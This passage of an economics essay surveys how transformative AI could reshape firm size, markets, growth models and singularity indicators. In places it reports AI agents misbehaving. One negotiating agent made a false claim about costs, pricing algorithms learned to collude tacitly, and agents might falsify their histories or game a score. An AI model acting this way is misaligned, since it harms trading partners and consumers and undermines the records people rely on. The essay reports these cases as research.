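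Part of the change since 2019 could be due to the measure, because job advertisements probably miss more AI use now that firms can subscribe to a chatbot. The model also treats AI as a tool that firms buy and leaves out the transfer of knowledge from local managers to headquarters. It is therefore better evidence about the spread of present AI than about the effects of transformative AI.

The findings of other studies are also mixed. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopt older, non-generative AI. But sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, and large incumbents often buy AI start-ups. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the top 5 percent of listed US companies by revenue are 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, although larger adopters use it less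 per employee.

Evidence on new firms suggests a shift towards smaller businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimates from Chinese company registrations that generative AI led to about 410,000 new firms, or 6 percent of all those founded in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The increase came from small firms, while the number of new large firms fell in the areas best placed to use AI.

### Goldfarb's objections

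In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move knowledge in the opposite direction. In a franchise, local work often follows a written manual, while headquarters holds the knowledge about marketing and supply chains that is hard to write down. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

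Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could instead decentralise ownership if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect coordination to favour central ownership where sites depend heavily on one another. But in their formula, AI that helps managers work alone raises a, and an increase in a from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the κ needed for headquarters ownership from 1.6 to 2.8. AI could therefore move ownership in either direction, depending on whether it increases the gain from coordination or local independence by more, and it is likely to increase both.

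Goldfarb also points out that coordination does not require common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of independent sellers who make their own business decisions. If a platform gave independent cafés the full coordination gain, managers in the model would have a stronger incentive to invest if they owned their cafés, whatever the value of κ. The platform might still become very powerful, especially if sellers had no alternative.

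This objection depends on many people having access to AI. Goldfarb expects rapid diffusion, noting that 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, and sees no specific reason in the chapter why transformative AI would spread less widely. But people who can use a chatbot may not have enough computing power to run thousands of agents. Competition between AI developers and the availability of open models would affect access to both.

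Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralisation, because one person would control a great deal of production. Goldfarb sees it as possible decentralisation, because individuals could compete with large corporations. A single such company would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reading, while a million of them would support Goldfarb's.

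### Limits to centralisation

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local:

- **Knowledge that resists codification.** People still have an advantage in reading facial expressions, handling objects and dealing with rare cases for which there is little data.
- **Communication delays.** A Mars rover cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program or military drone may have only milliseconds to react.
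- **Law.** Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent firms from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot.
- **Preferences.** People may want a human judge to pass sentence even if AI would decide equally well.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two, delays and knowledge, to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That is reasonable for delays, which hardly matter to a business such as a café, but less certain for knowledge, because some of it does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Sony Walkman, which Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. An AI at headquarters could run experiments too, but a single owner may try fewer kinds of idea than many competing owners would.

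Sinclair Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, adds that planning works inside a firm only because outside markets supply prices for what it buys and sells. This is a serious objection to running an entire economy from one centre, but firms could still become much larger as long as they trade with one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model supports only this more limited centralisation, because it compares owners within one business and does not include market prices.

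### Political effects

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig fear that economic centralisation would concentrate political power, because larger firms have more money for lobbying and those that run AI systems may also control how people find information. They also describe a slower danger, that people will have less reason to invest in education if local knowledge and judgement earn less. Past research links education to stable democracy. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, likewise warns that even benign centralisation has political and economic drawbacks.

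Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not model these effects, and they stress that the effects depend on how societies hold power to account. They list possible responses, including citizens' assemblies, rights to move personal data between companies, and public funds that would share the profits from AI, but do not endorse any of them.

Decentralisation also has dangers. Goldfarb warns that if powerful AI becomes widely available, more people could carry out cyberattacks, spread misinformation and develop advanced weapons. Governments could therefore face a conflict between preventing misuse, which is easier with a few AI providers, and preventing those providers from becoming too powerful.

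## AI agents in markets: why firms could become smaller

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to help headquarters run more businesses. But AI could also help independent businesses deal with one another, which would leave less for a headquarters to do. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could sharply reduce transaction costs by searching, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring deals cheaply. Coase saw these costs as the reason firms exist. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides with the same title, point out that many transaction costs are labour costs, which transformative AI would lower.

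Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not model these shifts. The direction is uncertain because agents can also make a firm cheaper to run.

### Making or buying a part

Suppose a carmaker needs a part that a specialist can make for $90 and the carmaker can make for $100. Finding the specialist, agreeing on terms and inspecting deliveries adds $50 a part, while managing production in-house adds $30.

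| | Cost of making | Cost of buying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 + 30 = $130 | 90 + 50 = $140 | Make |
| AI cuts outside costs by 60%, inside costs by 20% | 100 + 24 = $124 | 90 + 20 = $110 | Buy |
| AI cuts outside costs by 20%, inside costs by 60% | 100 + 12 = $112 | 90 + 40 = $130 | Make |
| AI cuts both by 40% | 100 + 18 = $118 | 90 + 30 = $120 | Make |
| AI cuts both by 80% | 100 + 6 = $106 | 90 + 10 = $100 | Buy |

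Coase's theory implies that firms will buy more from others when markets become cheaper to use, and make more themselves when management becomes cheaper. If both costs fall at the same rate, buying becomes the better choice once they have fallen by more than half, because production costs then matter most and a specialist supplier's are lower.

AI could erode that advantage too. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) notes that, with coding agents, writing a small program can be cheaper for a company than subscribing to one.

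The costs of contracting with outside firms may also fall more slowly than the agents' abilities suggest. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, considers a carmaker whose agent could write a contract detailed enough to cover a part that will change over time. The agent would need to know what the rest of the company is planning, and workers might hide how useful the new part is. Someone would have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could fully understand, and might be liable for what it contains. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical capability, perhaps by many years. Similarly, electricity and the petrol engine helped farming most through water pumps and tractors, which first needed new implements, mechanics and power grids.

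### Who would use agents and who would supply them

Shahidi and colleagues argue that people will use an agent when its time is cheaper than theirs, when it does the job better, or when they want to hide who is buying. Disney, for example, bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. The researchers expect agents to spread first in markets where people already rely on brokers or large platforms, such as housing and recruitment. A family that buys a home once a decade faces professionals who trade every day, and an agent could give the family access to experience from millions of sales.

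AI agents should be better at selling a house than at buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, such as the commute and the light in the kitchen. In an earlier version of their chapter on AI agents, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for matches for them. The copies can search an unlimited population, but each makes small errors in representing its person. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on the copies. For firms, this suggests that agents will be better at buying standard bolts than at choosing a partner to design an engine.

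Some companies that supply AI agents build their own models, and others adapt another company's. Human brokers often charge a percentage of the sale, and their fees can be high partly because the best brokers are scarce. AI agents should be cheaper because software costs almost nothing to copy, and some may be free to users and funded by advertising. But if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, customers may pay more when more is at stake.

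Ownership may matter more than price. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent has better access to the platform's data but may steer users towards the products that earn it most. The user's own agent can compare rival platforms, if they let it in. If platforms can keep such agents out, cheaper search will strengthen the platforms instead of independent sellers. (One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works at Amazon, which has an obvious interest in this question.)

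### New costs of trading through agents

AI agents make it easier to approach trading partners, so people may approach too many. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and send ten applications each, so every employer receives 100. If AI lets each person send 100, every employer receives 1,000. At $2 per application, the cost of screening for each job rises from $200 to $2,000, although the number of jobs hasn't changed. Employers can screen with AI too, but they can no longer treat a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant is especially interested. Platforms could restore that signal by charging for each application. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge AI agents for visits.

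Sellers will also try to influence agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist most advertising, but companies have begun to write web pages to appeal to language models, and sellers could make prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops persisted after the arrival of the internet, which economists had predicted would eliminate them.

Sellers' agents could also keep prices high without any agreement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, and evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations.

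AI agents also make identity harder to prove. One person could run a thousand agents that pose as separate customers, and banning an account would not help if that person could open another. Scanning people's irises, as the World Foundation does, can show that each account belongs to a different human, but this helps only if most people take part.

### Shared data and copied improvements

Hadfield and Koh describe forces that could make firms larger. The usual limits on a firm's size come from people, who communicate slowly, know more than they can explain and sometimes avoid work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any motive to avoid work.

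Agents also produce data as they work. A firm can use this data to improve its agents, then copy the improvement to all of them. Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 to develop and saves one cent a task. A firm whose agents do a million tasks a year would save $10,000 a year and take ten years to recover the cost. A firm with 100 million tasks a year would save $1 million in the first year. Like Romer's disk-drive design, the improvement is nonrival, so the largest user gains most from it. That firm can then cut its prices, grow further and collect more data.

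The same process could lead firms to expand into new industries if skills learned in one kind of work transfer to others. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs eventually cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

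The argument about data depends on each firm keeping its improvements to itself. If the company that supplies the agents collects data from all its customers, it can sell the improved agent to everyone. A small firm then saves the same cent per task as a large one, and the industry that supplies agents becomes concentrated instead.

The argument about incentives is harder to answer. All the agents inside a firm serve one owner, whereas a buyer's agent and a seller's agent serve owners who want different things. Better design could stop agents from shirking inside a firm without removing the conflict between firms. This is a reason to expect AI to lower management costs more than market costs, if a firm can control its agents.

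### Law and institutions for agents

AI agents that trade between firms need institutions that people take for granted. For example, a company must register before it can sue or be sued, and this legal status makes others willing to sign contracts with it. Hadfield and Koh note that agents have no comparable system, and discuss two ways to hold someone responsible for an agent's actions.

The law could require each agent to have a registered human or corporate owner who is liable for its actions. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it will do. Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with assets a court could seize. An agent with $10,000 could cause $1 million in damage, so this approach would probably require insurance or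 minimum capital.

Traders would also want records of how agents have behaved. Records encourage cooperation because others can refuse to deal with an agent that broke a contract. But a permanent blacklist would also punish agents for accidental breaches, and an agent might erase or falsify its history. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents in areas such as law and finance may need licences.

Engineers have built some of the necessary tools. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's MCP, which connects agents to resources, Coinbase's x402, which lets them pay, and the Ethereum standard ERC-8004, which covers identity and past behaviour. None of these determines which agents get a resource when many want it.

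Agents could themselves help solve that problem. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no two would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The method requires people to rank all their options, which few have the patience to do. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce rankings of thousands of options from a conversation.

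### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Klein and Wieczorek predict that firm sizes will diverge depending on how quickly an industry's knowledge becomes obsolete. They expect firms to grow in industries where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, because AI there mainly helps managers control larger organisations. In law, medicine and software, where knowledge changes quickly, they expect firms to buy from small specialists that spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

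Suppose a firm must spend $200,000 to update its compliance system each time the rules change. A specialist with 100 clients can charge each $2,000 per change, but dealing with the specialist costs each client another $50,000 a year. If the rules change once a decade, the firm pays an average of $20,000 a year to do the updates itself and $50,200 to buy them. If the rules change every year, it pays $200,000 to do the updates itself and $52,000 to buy them. Buying becomes cheaper when the rules change more often than about once every four years.

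If AI cuts the cost of dealing with the specialist by 90 percent, that threshold moves to once every 40 years, and many more firms buy from it. But if AI also cuts the cost of an update by 90 percent, the threshold returns to four years. The prediction therefore holds only if AI reduces the cost of trading faster than the cost of updating. Klein and Wieczorek reply that a firm's own AI tools quickly fall behind the newest models. That is plausible for a small firm, but a large one can spread the cost of updates over many divisions, much as the specialist spreads it over clients.

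In a "headless firm", a thin layer of shared technical standards passes each request to competing specialist agents and checks the results. Each supplier connects only to the common standard, which reduces the number of connections needed, as headquarters did for the cafés in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, but without common ownership.

Checking the work could use up this saving. In the model, a task that involves k suppliers costs

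b k^γ + d q k²

to check. The first term covers tests of each supplier's work, which become cheaper per supplier if γ is below 1 because firms can reuse them. The second covers making the results agree with one another, and q is the probability that a task requires this. Set b and d to 1 and γ to 0.5. If q is zero, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4. If q is 0.1, it rises from 3.6 to 29.6.

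Klein and Wieczorek conclude that their system suits research and drafting better than a bank's ledger, where all entries must agree. They say it loses its advantage if the probability q grows in proportion to the number of suppliers, k. That condition is too lenient, because q cannot exceed 1 and even a small constant q makes checking costs grow with the square of k.

Liability is another reason for large firms to survive. If a mistake in a contract would cost $1 million and an agent makes one such mistake per thousand contracts, the expected loss is $1,000 per contract, however cheap computing becomes. A well-capitalized company can carry that risk more easily than a tiny specialist. A company could also gain control of the standards and charge for access. Klein and Wieczorek, who run a business that builds infrastructure for such firms, acknowledge these dangers but have not tested their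 prediction against data on firm sizes.

### Experiments with trading agents

So far, agents have made some basic mistakes in experimental markets. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeats with AI agents an earlier human experiment in which sellers know more than buyers. AI sellers instructed to value efficiency often traded at a loss when they could have refused. In one setting, self-interested AI buyers kept returning to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out. An agent that ignores its alternatives in this way cannot choose well between making and buying.

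*Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept loss-making offers, even though it knew its own costs or how much the good was worth to it. In one negotiation between Claude and GPT-5.1, one of the agents made a false claim about costs. A simple rule can block loss-making trades, as a safeguard did in one of these experiments, but lies about costs are harder to detect.

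Unequal bargaining power may last longer than such errors. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), studies of negotiation between agents have found overspending and large performance gaps between models. Better models should overspend less, but a firm with the best agent would still have an advantage over one with a cheaper agent. Instructions can matter as much as the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, states that its results describe how agents behave under particular prompts, not a built-in bargaining style.

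Some evidence is more favourable. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job seekers had better outcomes when AI interviewed them than when people did. They also cite a study in which an algorithm's help with written applications made job seekers more likely to be hired.

*Diagon* (2026) sets up a more direct test, comparing agents that can buy work from one another with agents that must do everything themselves. It also tracks whether trade becomes concentrated among a few agents. But agents in a simulated market don't own factories or sign leases, so their choices are a limited guide to what real firms would do in-house and what they would buy.

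### Could one person run a billion-dollar company?

Sam Altman predicted a one-person company valued at a billion dollars, according to Fortune (2024). Very small companies had reached that valuation long before AI agents.

| Company | Staff | Sale price or yearly revenue | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2012 | 13 | $1 billion sale price | $77 million |
| WhatsApp, 2014 | 55 | $19 billion sale price | $345 million |
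| Midjourney | Under 40 | $200 million revenue (estimate) | Over $5 million |
| Hims & Hers, 2025 | 2,442 | $2.4 billion revenue | $1 million |
| Medvi, 2026 | 2 | $1.8 billion revenue (projected) | $900 million |

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, comes closest to Altman's prediction. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* cites New York Times figures showing that the founder, Matthew Gallagher, had hired only his brother. Medvi's profit margin was nearly three times the 5.5 percent at Hims & Hers, a competitor. At that margin, Medvi's projected revenue would yield almost $300 million a year in profit, enough for a billion-dollar valuation if investors expected the profits to last. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

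Medvi's two people do only part of its work. AI handled coding, marketing and customer service, according to the newsletter The Changelog, while outside partners provided the doctors, pharmacies and legal compliance. If those partners need as many people per dollar of sales as Hims & Hers, about 1,800 people work on Medvi's orders. Much of the labour has moved outside the firm, so Medvi is a better example of Coase's theory than of a company without workers.

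One person could plausibly run a billion-dollar company with rented AI and outside partners, but keeping the profits would be difficult. At a valuation of twenty times yearly profit, the company would need to earn $50 million a year. Others could copy the business, and the partners or the AI supplier could raise their prices. The founder would need something that rivals cannot easily obtain, such as a patent, a trusted brand or a large network of users like those of Instagram and WhatsApp.

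Famous cases are also weak evidence about ordinary firms. The AI start-ups that Kim and Koning studied were only about a quarter smaller than comparable companies. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of more than 41 million one-person businesses in the United States, but that figure does not show how many do work that larger firms used to do.

Headcount can also be misleading, because it falls both when AI replaces staff and when a firm outsources work. A firm's spending on other companies' goods and services, as a share of its sales, distinguishes the two more clearly. If a company with $100 million in sales increases this spending from $40 million to $60 million, it has become less integrated even if its headcount is unchanged. If agents mainly lower the cost of using markets, the share, excluding spending on AI itself, should rise faster at firms that adopt agents than at similar firms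 that do not.

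## Where standard growth theory and theories of the firm may fail

Spending on outside suppliers shows how integrated a firm is only if it is clear where one firm ends and the next begins. Advanced AI could blur that line and others that economists normally take for granted, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues in a widely discussed essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). Kulveit describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so the conclusions depend on what the economist chose to keep, and economists made those choices for an economy of people. Kulveit considers most models of the world after AGI irrelevant or misleading, including Acemoglu's 2024 paper and Trammell's essay on capital.

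Tom Cunningham has observed that there is no standard model of AI's economic effects. Acemoglu models AI as a cost saving on certain tasks, Davidson models it as a supply of researchers, and Ide and Talamàs model it as a problem-solver with limited knowledge. Without a common model, it is hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree about the facts or about what AI is. Still, nearly all the growth models share some assumptions.

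### A fixed list of tasks

Most task models, like Jones and Tonetti's, have a fixed list of tasks, but in practice the list changes. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. By the time AI can do the tasks of 2016 well, people may be doing new ones.

Defenders of standard growth theory can point out that Acemoglu and Restrepo built the race between automation and new tasks into a growth model in 2016. In a simple version, machines take over 10 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, while new tasks, which all start with people, increase the total number of tasks by 1 percent a year. People's share of tasks then settles at 0.01/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 9 percent. If automation is twice as fast, the share settles at about 5 percent. But if AI can do each new task as soon as somebody invents it,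 the share goes to zero.

In the past, people did new tasks first because somebody had to design a machine for each one. General-purpose AI may be able to do new tasks without that delay. Nordhaus expects superintelligent machines to automate tasks faster than new tasks for people appear, because the machines would also take over the work of automation.

### The line between labour and capital

In standard models, people can own capital and produce more of it, while labour is limited by the population and nobody can own it. AI systems multiply like capital but learn and make decisions like workers. Kulveit notes that the distinction between capital and labour has been unclear before, since slaves in a slave economy could count as either.

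Growth theory doesn't need the line. Output depends on what an input can do and how fast it multiplies, and Restrepo adds people and compute in the same units. The line matters more for wages. Economists often argue that people will keep well-paid work through comparative advantage, since even a superior AI must give up one job to do another. Kulveit replies that an AI can start another copy of itself, so it gives up only the cost of the copy. Comparative advantage could then still hold with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage.

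Restrepo's model already includes this argument, because its workers earn the cost of the compute that could replace them. A low money wage might also buy a lot if AI made most goods equally cheap. But the model leaves out the cost of dealing with people at all, which Kulveit identifies. If an hour of human work saves $2 of compute, but a much faster machine uses $3 of compute to explain and check that work, the firm will not hire the person at any wage.

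### One production function, fitted to ordinary times

Most growth models summarise the whole economy in one production function and estimate its parameters from past data. Nordhaus's model shows how much can depend on a single parameter. It has a fixed workforce and a stock of information capital (computers and software) that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. In the table, capital initially earns a third of income.

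| Elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls to zero |
| Exactly 1 | 5% a year |
| Above 1 | Rises without limit |

With an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. But Nordhaus found that estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole are close to 1 and cannot be reliably distinguished from it. Past data therefore do not show which row of the table applies.

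Extrapolation is also a problem, because parameter values that fit the past equally well can imply very different effects from a much larger change. As explained earlier, historical data mostly pin down the ratio λ/β in research, so a λ of 1 with a β of 3 fits about as well as a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.75. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000, the flow of ideas would rise 1,000-fold under the first pair of values and less than sixfold under the second.

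Chatterji and colleagues suggest that economists could keep their standard tools by adding machine intelligence to the production function as another input with its own price, and that the remaining difficulties would be mainly empirical. The algebra allows this, but the empirical difficulties are severe because the data come from economies that grew by a few percent a year. Critics must extrapolate too, since a forecast of continued 2 percent growth also assumes that the future will resemble the past.

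### Human preferences and secure property

Besides becoming buyers themselves, as an earlier section described, AI systems might also change what people want, Kulveit adds. Economists usually take preferences as given and judge an outcome by how well it satisfies them. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old among adults, who can change the child's wishes through persuasion, manipulation or just new experiences. If AI shaped demand like this, rising spending would no longer be good evidence that people were better off.

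Economics has some tools for this problem, including models of how parents form their children's preferences, but work on AI and growth rarely uses them. Kulveit thinks people may need strong legal protection from such influence. One reader of Kulveit's essay replies that liberal societies already restrict addictive products while leaving most choices free.

Growth models also assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out that much property is a database entry, which protects the owner only as long as a government can and will enforce it. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would weaken society's incentive to care about people and make those already in power more effective and harder to remove.

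Insecure property might not stop growth. In the all-machine economy, a machine yields two thirds of its cost each year and loses 6 percent to wear. An owner who faced a 30 percent risk of confiscation each year would still expect to gain about 31 percent. If machines yielded only 10 percent, the same risk would stop investment. The stock of very productive machines could therefore keep growing under a bad government, and whoever seized them could keep running them. The assumption of secure property matters more for forecasts of who benefits than for forecasts of growth. One such forecast is the idea that people could live on shares in AI companies.

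### Can task models be extended again?

Economists have already used task models to account for tractors, computers and industrial robots, and they keep extending the models. Restrepo modeled an economy in which machines can do every kind of work. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as data accumulate. In its model, data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

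These extensions change what the models assume about what machines can do and how they learn. Economists have done much less work on who controls the machines and whose preferences count, so the defence of standard theory is stronger for forecasts of output than of human welfare.

Kulveit accepts narrow models whose scope is clearly stated, but objects to presenting them as general forecasts. To show how easily such forecasts could fail, Kulveit imagines ten neglected considerations, each with a 60 percent chance of turning out as economists assume. If the ten are independent, all of them do so in only 0.6 percent of cases. The calculation looks less damaging if they are related, as does Moll and Imas's list of five assumptions. Some considerations also matter only for particular conclusions, as the confiscation example shows.

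Professional incentives may slow the search for better models. In a comment on the essay, an economist who works on AI agrees with Kulveit and writes that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

### What infinite output means

A predicted date for infinite output shows where the equations must break down, as do the explosion dates in Ord's analysis of software. Limits on how fast output can grow usually matter before limits on how large it can get. The table uses the explosive economy from the first section, which starts at 2 percent growth and reaches a singularity in year 50. The last column assumes that output can no more than double each year, because factories and power stations take time to build.

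| Output relative to the start | Year reached without limits | Year reached if output can at most double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | 53.4 |
| 10,000 | 49.995 | 56.7 |

Without the limit, the last tenfold increase would take about 16 days, which no construction industry could manage. With the limit, there is no singularity, but output still rises 10,000-fold less than seven years after the singularity would have occurred, so a transformation remains possible.

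Finance could impose a similar limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that if firms can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of their capital, the capital stock can grow at most exponentially in the long run. The paper proposes using data on chip factories, power supply and supply chains to assess whether runaway growth is possible.

Energy limits the eventual size of the economy. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface after about 33 years. Nordhaus replies that the energy needed per unit of output can fall. The energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But this is a poor guide to physical work, because lifting a tonne by one metre takes at least 9,800 joules with any machine. An economy that mostly produced computation could therefore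 grow much further on a given energy supply than one that mostly moved things.

### Human assumptions in theories of the firm

Theories of the firm depend even more directly on human traits. Chatterji and colleagues argue that transformative AI would require economists to reconsider several leading theories, but they only sketch the reasons.

Transaction-cost theory, which Oliver Williamson developed from Coase's work, emphasises opportunism, like that of the coal mine in Hart's example. Chatterji and colleagues think opportunism might matter less if machines carried out most transactions. AI agents could write fuller contracts, and a customer might test a copy of the supplier's agent before signing. But the agents would still serve owners with conflicting interests, so AI would remove the risk of opportunism only if traders could verify what an agent would do.

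Outsourcing also puts a firm's secrets at risk, because a supplier may learn its methods and use them elsewhere. Chatterji and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could let firms work out their competitors' secrets anyway. A firm would then lose less by sharing its methods with suppliers, and would have less reason to keep the work in-house.

Property-rights theory also depends on human effort. An AI café manager might work just as hard without a share of the profit, which would remove the reason given earlier for local ownership. But the people who develop and adapt the AI would still need a reason to invest, and contracts would still leave some decisions to the owner. If computing infrastructure becomes the most valuable asset, as Chatterji and colleagues suggest it might, the theory would have to explain who should own it.

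Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz based their 1972 theory of team production on the difficulty of telling who contributed what. Suppose ten people share the proceeds of their work equally. An extra hour from one of them would add $100 to the proceeds but require effort that the person values at $30. The person would receive only $10 of the $100, so nobody works the extra hour. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is an owner who monitors the team and keeps whatever remains after paying wages.

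AI agents do not get tired, and software can record everything they do. A firm could even measure one agent's contribution by repeating the task without that agent. This would remove much of the need for the monitor that Alchian and Demsetz describe. But the firm would still need to know whether the work was good, and an agent trained to maximise a score may do badly on anything the score omits.

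Firms also exist because some knowledge is hard to transfer. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of Matsushita, a Japanese company that could not get its bread-making machine to knead properly in 1985. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel baker, then worked with engineers for another year to reproduce the baker's twisting motion. If an AI system learned such a skill, a firm could copy the skill as a file, even if nobody could explain how it worked. The firm's advantage would then come from controlling who may copy the file.

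Many models also assume that firms can adjust their workforce quickly but need time to change their capital. AI could reverse this if a company could rent a thousand expert agents within an hour but needed years to retrain its human staff.

Copying AI systems creates a problem for every theory that relies on counting firms or agents. Kulveit asks where one AI system ends and another begins if systems can copy themselves, split and merge. For example, if ten shops let copies of the same model set their prices, it is unclear whether they are ten competitors or one. Kulveit adds that AI could make both markets and large organisations much cheaper to run, so the word "firm" may become less meaningful.

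Chatterji and colleagues analyse only AI that falls short of an all-knowing planner, which could make firms obsolete. But even very capable systems might struggle to allocate scarce resources among agents with different aims. Attention would also remain scarce in one sense, because computing power used for one decision would be unavailable for another. The part of organisational theory that deals with scarce attention therefore seems likely to survive, unlike the parts that depend on fatigue or on the difficulty of explaining a skill.

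### Tests for an approaching singularity

If AI does change how the economy works, some statistics should move before output explodes. In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, by Brynjolfsson, Trammell and Connacher Murphy, keeps three of the tests. The table compares the results in Nordhaus's 2017 draft with the tracker's July 2026 ratings.

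| Test | Result in 2017 | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
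| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now: hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the data he used, capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when that share reaches 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 at that pace.

The date assumes a steady trend, and a change of regime would end that trend. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital's share rises from 40 to 55 percent by 2030. At that pace it would pass 80 percent before 2040. The tests also measure whether information capital is gradually replacing labour across the economy. AI that improves its own software could advance a long way inside a few companies before any of these statistics changed.

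In July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The neutral indicators included output growth, TFP growth and labour productivity growth. Overall, the tracker found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

To rate an indicator, the researchers estimate its normal variation up to 2019 and simulate what it would have done if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value above 80 percent of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 percent as strong. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 mild or strong ratings across 12 indicators, and the researchers found six. But the method also counts any trend that simply continued after 2010. The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of capital, are weak evidence of anything new because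 both reflect rises that began long before modern AI.

The most direct indicator is the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines without paid human work, as in the all-machine economy. The share is flat or slightly falling.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that AI's benefits began to arrive in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues against this view because working hours have fallen during the recent gains, whereas faster output led the boom of the 1990s. But falling hours could also be an early effect of AI replacing workers, so they do not settle whether AI's benefits have begun to arrive.

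### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets could react sooner than economic statistics, because investors care about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is

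r = ρ + p + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a rate of 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent, and so does growth of 2 percent with an 8 percent yearly chance of extinction.

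In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

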